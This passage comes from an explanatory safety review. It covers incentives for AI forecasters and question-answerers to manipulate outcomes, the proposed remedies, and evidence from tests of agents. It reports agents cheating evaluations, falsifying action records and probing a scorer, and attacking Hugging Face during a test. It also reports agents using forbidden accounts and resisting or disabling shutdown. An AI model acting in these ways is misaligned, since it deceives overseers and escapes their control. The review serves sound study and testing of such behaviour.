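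- One system tries to be accurate given what it knows when it answers, and another tries to turn out right. Suppose each predicts on Monday that the river will be high on Friday, and on Wednesday someone asks whether to open a dam upstream. Only the second would recommend opening the dam to make Monday's forecast come true.
- One system predicts what will happen, and another predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.
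- One system treats its choice as separate from those of its copies, and another is open to acausal trade with them.

Rubi and Johannes think training may favor honest reporting because it is simpler. An honest reporter and a score-maximizer must both work out the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also calculate what to announce. Their explanation is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it, and a small saving in calculation may not determine what a large network learns.

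Designers can train for myopia by making each question a separate episode and drawing the questions from a list that earlier answers can't change. Rubi and Johannes think this could plausibly produce myopia by default, but they know of no way to make it more likely or to check the result. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that designers should also avoid selecting among many versions of a system by their long-run scores. The drawback of myopia is that people would have to plan any experiments that improve only later answers.

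A stricter approach would score the system only on what happens within a short period, such as a day. If the score included unsettled forecasts, the system could gain immediately by influencing how likely they looked to come true. But if it included only forecasts settled that day, the system would have no reason to be accurate about next year. A long chain of one-day forecasts might be used to predict that far ahead, but Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic that this would lead to safe predictions.

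### Scoring forecasters against each other

People often want forecasts to help them choose between actions. They can ask what would happen under each one, but a single forecaster may gain by lying about an action so that nobody takes it, as in the example of the two drugs. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes removing this gain by scoring forecasters against each other.

In Hudson's example, a hospital decides which patients get extra care. Patients of a certain type die 90 percent of the time without it and 20 percent with it. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that 95 percent would die even with the care, the hospital withholds it, nobody finds out that the claim was false, and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

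Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this in general if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Rewarding the forecaster for good outcomes would avoid the problem, but designers would have to specify which outcomes are good.

Now suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, A and B. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the other's, and for each action the hospital believes whichever forecast is more favorable. Both correctly report the 90 percent death rate without care. The table shows what happens when they report different death rates for patients who receive care.

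| A's forecast of deaths with care | B's forecast of deaths with care | Hospital's decision | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Care | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Care | −0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No care | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | Care | 0.56 |

A does better by forecasting honestly, whatever B forecasts. A no longer gains by persuading the hospital to choose a more predictable action, because that would make B's forecasts more accurate by the same amount.

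Hudson's main result extends this to two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. If all of them are honest, none can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Whenever none can gain that way, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they also knew those probabilities. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring, in which one forecaster's gain is always the others' loss, can achieve this. The guarantee of strict honesty covers only forecasts about the action taken, so a forecast about a rejected action may still be wrong.

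In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training models on the zero-sum score improved both their forecasts and the resulting decisions. This training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than taking away the reward for manipulation.

The effect on the other incentives depends on how evenly matched the forecasters are. If both know the truth, each has an expected score of zero on every question, so neither gains from easier ones. If one is better, it gains from questions where its lead is largest. Knowledge and computing power remain valuable because they help a forecaster get ahead, and each forecaster also gains if the other receives bad data. But the two can't both gain by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero.

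The method requires at least two well-informed forecasters and a list of possible actions. The list can be long, because Hudson's search procedure repeatedly compares one half of the remaining actions with the other. It would need only 10 rounds to choose from 1,024 actions.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. The other part, the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question.

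Suppose the clinic's records have two equally plausible explanations, that the pill helps and that the patients who took it had mild cases. If everyone took the pill, 80 percent would recover according to the first explanation and 60 percent according to the second. The inference machine should average the two and give a new patient who takes the pill a 70 percent chance of recovery, because picking one explanation would make its answer more confident than the evidence allows.

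A language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or pursuing their own goals. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote a sentence. They might have written it because it is true, for example, or because they wanted to deceive.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the means of acting to stating probabilities, and tries to leave out the goals. In theory, each question has one correct probability given the data and the initial weights on the theories, so the system cannot choose among answers based on their effects. But a neural network can only approximate that probability.

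They accept that agency might still emerge. Training that favored long-term accuracy would reward a system for making the world more predictable, and even a system that only tried to be correct might have to choose between self-fulfilling predictions. If users asked for plans, the most probable ones might include the instrumental goals of the agents that would carry them out.

Their main safeguard is a form of offline training in which the objective is fixed and the system's answers can't affect the data. They also suggest giving the system no memory between questions and having it predict a world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, though predicting such a world brings back the difficulties of counterfactual oracles.

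### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and several of the same colleagues develop this safeguard into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which means that no part of the training process may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. This rule covers the loss, the method for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to release. Developers may record the effects of the system's answers and include them in the training data for a later system, but not in the data for the current training run.

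The system may still predict the effects of its own answers. For example, it can estimate that forecasts of 0.10 and 0.98 for the bank would each be accurate once announced. Ordinary software outside the predictor searches for forecasts that stay accurate once announced. If it finds more than one, it chooses by a written rule that people can inspect. The rule might prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, in which case the designers have to define harm.

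The mathematical version of the requirement uses symmetry. If possible futures are relabeled in a way that leaves the past and all the system's starting probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally toward −5. It could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain-language requirement.

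Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with a check that withholds answers it predicts to be harmful, would still raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

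probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because it only averages over the bands. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is a misleading guide to real networks, because they reuse what they learn. A single tendency to underrate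 subtle manipulation could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and if that tendency had a 1 percent chance of arising, the harm would have a 1 percent chance too. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band, which could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors. The author and the critic disagreed about the same question in the 2022 forum discussion. Ordinary training on old records also lacks such a signal, but the author worried that a predictor with hidden aims might do well at it anyway. If the habits that make predictors accurate also make them more likely to be dangerous, C could be large even though training doesn't reward danger. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is limited. They suggest testing whether the information that guides training,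 such as the gradients, can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar losses. If it can, C may be large.

They also give a weaker result that doesn't need this assumption. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the correct probabilities for its data, so it becomes safe if a system using those exact probabilities would be safe. This doesn't establish whether the predictor is safe before training gets close enough. Both results cover dangers that come from the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by poor data.

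The paper reports no experiments. It sets requirements for software that would turn ordinary documents into suitable training data, but doesn't supply that software. The predictor also couldn't start from an existing language model or learn by trial and error from the effects of its actions, so developers would have to give up much of what makes current systems useful. It is unknown whether a system trained this way could compete with current ones.

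### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a predictor with no goals can become part of a system that has goals. Someone could write a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do next to make as much money as possible, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next query. If the predictor is accurate and such an agent would acquire more computers, the program will acquire them too. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection in their own 2025 proposal, and note that a user could build such a system without intending to.

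Their reply is to use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an answer or action leads to harm and block it if the probability were too high. The 2026 paper adds that any goals should be in the surrounding program, where people can read them. The program could search the web or run calculations to answer a question better, but its successes couldn't be used to train the predictor to influence the world.

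This is a good reply to the claim that a useful system must have hidden goals, but it doesn't make the combined system safe. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work. Small risks can also add up. If the guardrail let each action multiply the odds of a disaster by up to 1.01, and these increases combined, 1,000 actions could raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to about 2 percent. The predictor's training also doesn't prevent a person from running it without the guardrail.

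### The remedies compared

In this table, "remains" means the advantage would still raise the system's score. The last two remedies instead aim to produce a system that doesn't choose answers for their effects, even where an advantage would help it.

| Remedy | Firsthand experience | Control over inputs and events | More computing power | Narrow, easy questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
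| Counterfactual oracle | Remains, but an answer can't be used to get it in time | Removes influence through the answer; tampering with the grader remains | Remains, but an answer can't be used to get it in time | Removed only if each answer is a separate episode | Lost answers, few graded examples, and forecasts of a world without the forecast |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Remains | Remains, with fewer ways to act on it | Remains | Removed only if each answer is a separate episode | Only short answers from a fixed list |
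| Myopic objective | Remains for the present question | Remains for the present question | Remains for the present question | Removed | No reason to gather data for later questions |
| Joint scoring | Remains, to get ahead of the other forecaster | Removes the gain from steering decisions; adds one from spoiling the other's data | Remains, to get ahead of the other forecaster | Removed between equals; otherwise favors questions where the other is weak | Several well-informed forecasters, and unreliable forecasts about rejected actions |
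| Consequence-blindness | No answer aims at it | No answer aims at it | No answer aims at it | No answer aims at it | No known way to train it reliably or check for it |
| Scientist AI with consequence-invariant training | Training never rewards an answer for getting it | Training never rewards it; outside software chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts | Training never rewards an answer for getting it | Training never rewards an answer for getting them | Untested; requires new training data and gives up trial-and-error learning |

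## What tested and deployed systems have done

Most of the recent evidence on the four claims comes from language models that can run programs, read files or use the internet. Researchers usually call such a model an *agent*, whether or not it has goals of its own. An agent can act on an incentive in many more ways than a system that can only return answers, so its behavior is an imperfect guide to what such a system would do.

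### Inputs and grading

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests included over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

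| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some cases, the model obtained hidden information about a task's tests or its expected answer. It found out what the grader would accept, but didn't alter its grade directly. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

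Agents went much further in July, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

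Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete in the permitted way. They soon found another way to produce the hidden data, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject the result, so they looked for ways to falsify the record, interfere with the grading, or learn more about the scorer. They thought private data at Hugging Face might help. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, though about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, mostly tests of the method.

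The agents acted on a mistaken belief that the scorer would check their records. OpenAI had not set it up to do so, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the data they already had. An evaluator who knew the real scoring rule and assumed the agents did too would not have predicted the attack.

To study motives, METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several motives, and the systems classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although copies of that model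 made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehavior, but it chose the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own tests. The list therefore shows that agents sometimes act this way without a test designed to provoke it, but not how often they do.

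### Computing power and other resources

The agents in the July incident also used another organization's rented cloud computer without permission. METR reports that they used it mainly to reach the internet more easily and to prepare the attack. This use is therefore weak evidence that a system would seek more compute to think for longer.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested more directly whether agents take resources. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to start a job on specialized processors before a deadline, and it can either request a larger allowance or use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. In another task, it can cover a budget shortfall with credits from another team. Other tasks let the agent interfere with controls that are about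 to end a training run or shut down the machine it is using.

Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The agents took the shortcut or interfered with a control in 86 attempts, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, or 17 percent of their own attempts. The rate for the other eight models combined was about 2 percent.

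Blocking the official procedure, so that the agent could finish only by taking a forbidden shortcut, had the largest effect. It raised the rate of taking the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 attempts. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect, so they responded more to whether the shortcut was necessary than to how urgent the task sounded. Most agents still did not take the shortcut when nothing else would work.

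In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a system much closer to a pure question-answerer, the small language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which could reply only in text. They gave successive versions of the model 76 prompts that invite reasoning about evading shutdown, breaking into computers, copying itself, or deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each reply contained such reasoning.

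After the model had learned from example answers, 19 of its 76 replies, or 25.0 percent, contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38.2 percent after a second stage of training, which used pairs of answers with the better one marked. The third stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The share peaked at 46.1 percent early in this stage but fell to 11.8 percent in the final version. Compared with the version trained only on example answers, the final version stopped giving such replies to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3.

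This is some evidence that rewarding correct answers does not steadily make a question-answering system more inclined to seek power. But the model only wrote about these plans, and nothing it wrote could have brought it more compute or a higher score. The judging was also uncertain, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of replies at the peak, though on 88 percent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also cut replies off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the limit may have removed more of their replies than of earlier versions' replies.

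METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave little weight to benchmarks of this kind when assessing the risk from agents inside AI companies. It considered real incidents and the incentives that training creates, among other evidence.

### Knowledge

The July incident is also the clearest case here of agents seeking information nobody had asked them to get. They searched for private datasets, other agents' records and details of the scorer. In a few experiments, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the other agents after its own run ended, when it could no longer use the information itself.

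According to METR, agents often had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something interesting to share, and the AI analysis classified 44 of the 100 as exploring opportunistically. This could be a reasonable way to find useful surprises, or it could be closer to curiosity in the sense discussed earlier. The messages and reasoning don't show which, because nobody offered these agents information that they knew was useless.

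Most unrequested information-gathering is much less serious. In the shutdown tests described below, some models listed the files on their machine or tried to read the shutdown program before deciding what to do. A careful human programmer might do the same. The METR catalogue includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. But the catalogue grades incidents by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed, so the totals do not show how many involved gathering information.

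### Easier questions

None of these tests measured whether a question-answering system steers people toward questions it finds easy. The most direct experiments are still the small ones by Krueger and colleagues, in which some learning methods gave up immediate accuracy to make later inputs easier.

In the nearest case from July, the agents with impossible tasks tried to replace them with easier ones. They built altered versions of the software they had to break into, so that the specified flaw would work. METR never saw them get the test to use an altered version.

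This attempt concerned the present task, not the range of later ones. Even a system with a myopic objective could gain from it, because the question is not fixed if the agent can change the task after receiving it.

### Four explanations

The model may have behaved this way because its instructions were ambiguous, because it was playing a role, or because training had rewarded similar shortcuts. It may also have reasoned from a goal to the means of achieving it, as the six-step argument assumes.

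Shutdown tests give the best evidence about ambiguous instructions. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown program in order to finish a set of math problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar test. Partway through the problems, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Allowing the shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The study ran 1,000 trials of each version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent with access to files and commands.

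| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure counts only the trials in which the model immediately asked for the next problem. Google DeepMind counted any other action as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting early, so the other 93 percent of trials were not necessarily sabotage. With the clearer instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 trials. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive, though they did not rule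 out a mild preference for survival.

Clear instructions have not worked as well in every test. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's increasingly strict prompts reduced resistance but did not end it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter prompts. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that the results depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own.

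Critics of the DeepMind analysis made the good objection that a model may see that avoiding shutdown would help it finish a task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. The trial in which shutdown came after the task is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but it is consistent with reasoning from goal to means, because staying on no longer helped with the task. One participant in the discussion called such reasoning *narrow* instrumental convergence. The model avoids shutdown because of its current instructions, and may have no general tendency to preserve itself.

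A model may also treat a strange situation as a puzzle or a story. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to comply but did not do so immediately, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes other Google DeepMind research in which scheming almost disappeared when prompts no longer stressed the model's goal.

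Fortune also describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz whose prompts did not stress the goal. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another model with which it had a good history. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, so reasoning from the task alone can't easily explain this result. Role-play or a learned habit of cooperation might explain it better.

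Learned habits may also explain part of the July incident. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. An agent that counted only its own score would do this only if it had little to lose, and some agents did think they had already forfeited their chance. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that in some training, agents had learned to work with other agents, and the investigators did not examine how the behavior arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct as an open question for independent investigations.

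Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the attack itself. The instructions named the one permitted method and warned that other methods would fail, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. There are also clear signs that agents reasoned about how to achieve their goals. One agent considered interfering with the grading but decided against it after judging that this had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent.

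A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action, so it is not conclusive evidence. Changing the situation and observing what the model does gives better evidence.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The behavior stops once the instructions say what has priority |
| Role-play | The behavior stops when researchers remove signs of a test or story but leave the incentive |
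| Habit from rewarded shortcuts | The behavior continues when the shortcut is useless, but is absent in a similar model whose training never rewarded such shortcuts |
| Reasoning from goal to means | The behavior stops when the shortcut is useless, and the model finds unfamiliar alternatives when researchers block it |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a comparison of this kind. The agent has permission to use the shortcut in two of their conditions, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one. A model that uses it equally often in both is probably not choosing it for its usefulness. The explanations can also overlap, since training may reward a habit of looking for whatever raises the score.

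### Testing a question-answerer

For a system that only returns answers, an evaluator should measure whether its behavior changes when an answer could affect its grade, its compute or its next question. The evaluator can ask the same questions under three conditions:

- No route: nothing the system writes can affect these things.
- Useless route: its answer can affect one of them, but the change would not raise its score.
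- Useful route: its answer can affect one of them, and the change would raise its score.

The system has to be able to tell which condition applies. If it behaves differently with a useful route than with a useless one, that is evidence that it responds to the incentive. If it behaves the same with both but differently with no route, it may be reacting merely to the presence of an opportunity.

The evaluator could test for influence over events by simulating the coin described earlier, whose bias depends on the forecast. An honest forecaster should announce about 0.64, and one that steers for the best expected Brier score should announce 0.75. The evaluator could test for influence over the grader by comparing the system's answers when they are graded against a fixed answer key with its answers when a person who doesn't know the answers grades its explanations. More persuasive wrong answers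 with the human grader would be a warning sign.

To test whether a system seeks computing power, an evaluator could offer extra attempts whenever the system rates a question as difficult. The questions would include some where more attempts should improve the answer, and some where they would not help because the system should already be certain. An honest request for more time is harmless, so the evaluator should look for exaggerated difficulty ratings, or for deliberately worse answers that make the extra attempts seem necessary.

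To test whether the system seeks easier questions, the evaluator could compare its answers to a fixed list of questions with its answers in a conversation where a wrong answer to a hard question leads to easier ones. The conversation has to be long enough to make the wrong answer worthwhile, which took four more questions in the earlier example. The evaluator should count wrong answers to questions that the system can answer under other conditions, and check whether the system's suggested follow-up questions become easier.

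The instructions should say that accuracy on the present question has priority and should not ask the system to maximize its score. Otherwise, a system that steers may only be doing what it thought the evaluator wanted. The evaluator should also vary how much the situation looks like a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and said a model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection.

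Rare behavior takes many trials to find. If a system steers in 1 percent of trials with a useless route and 5 percent with a useful one, an evaluator needs about 280 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even if a system never steers in 1,000 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a system that answered a million similar questions a day would steer 3,000 times daily.
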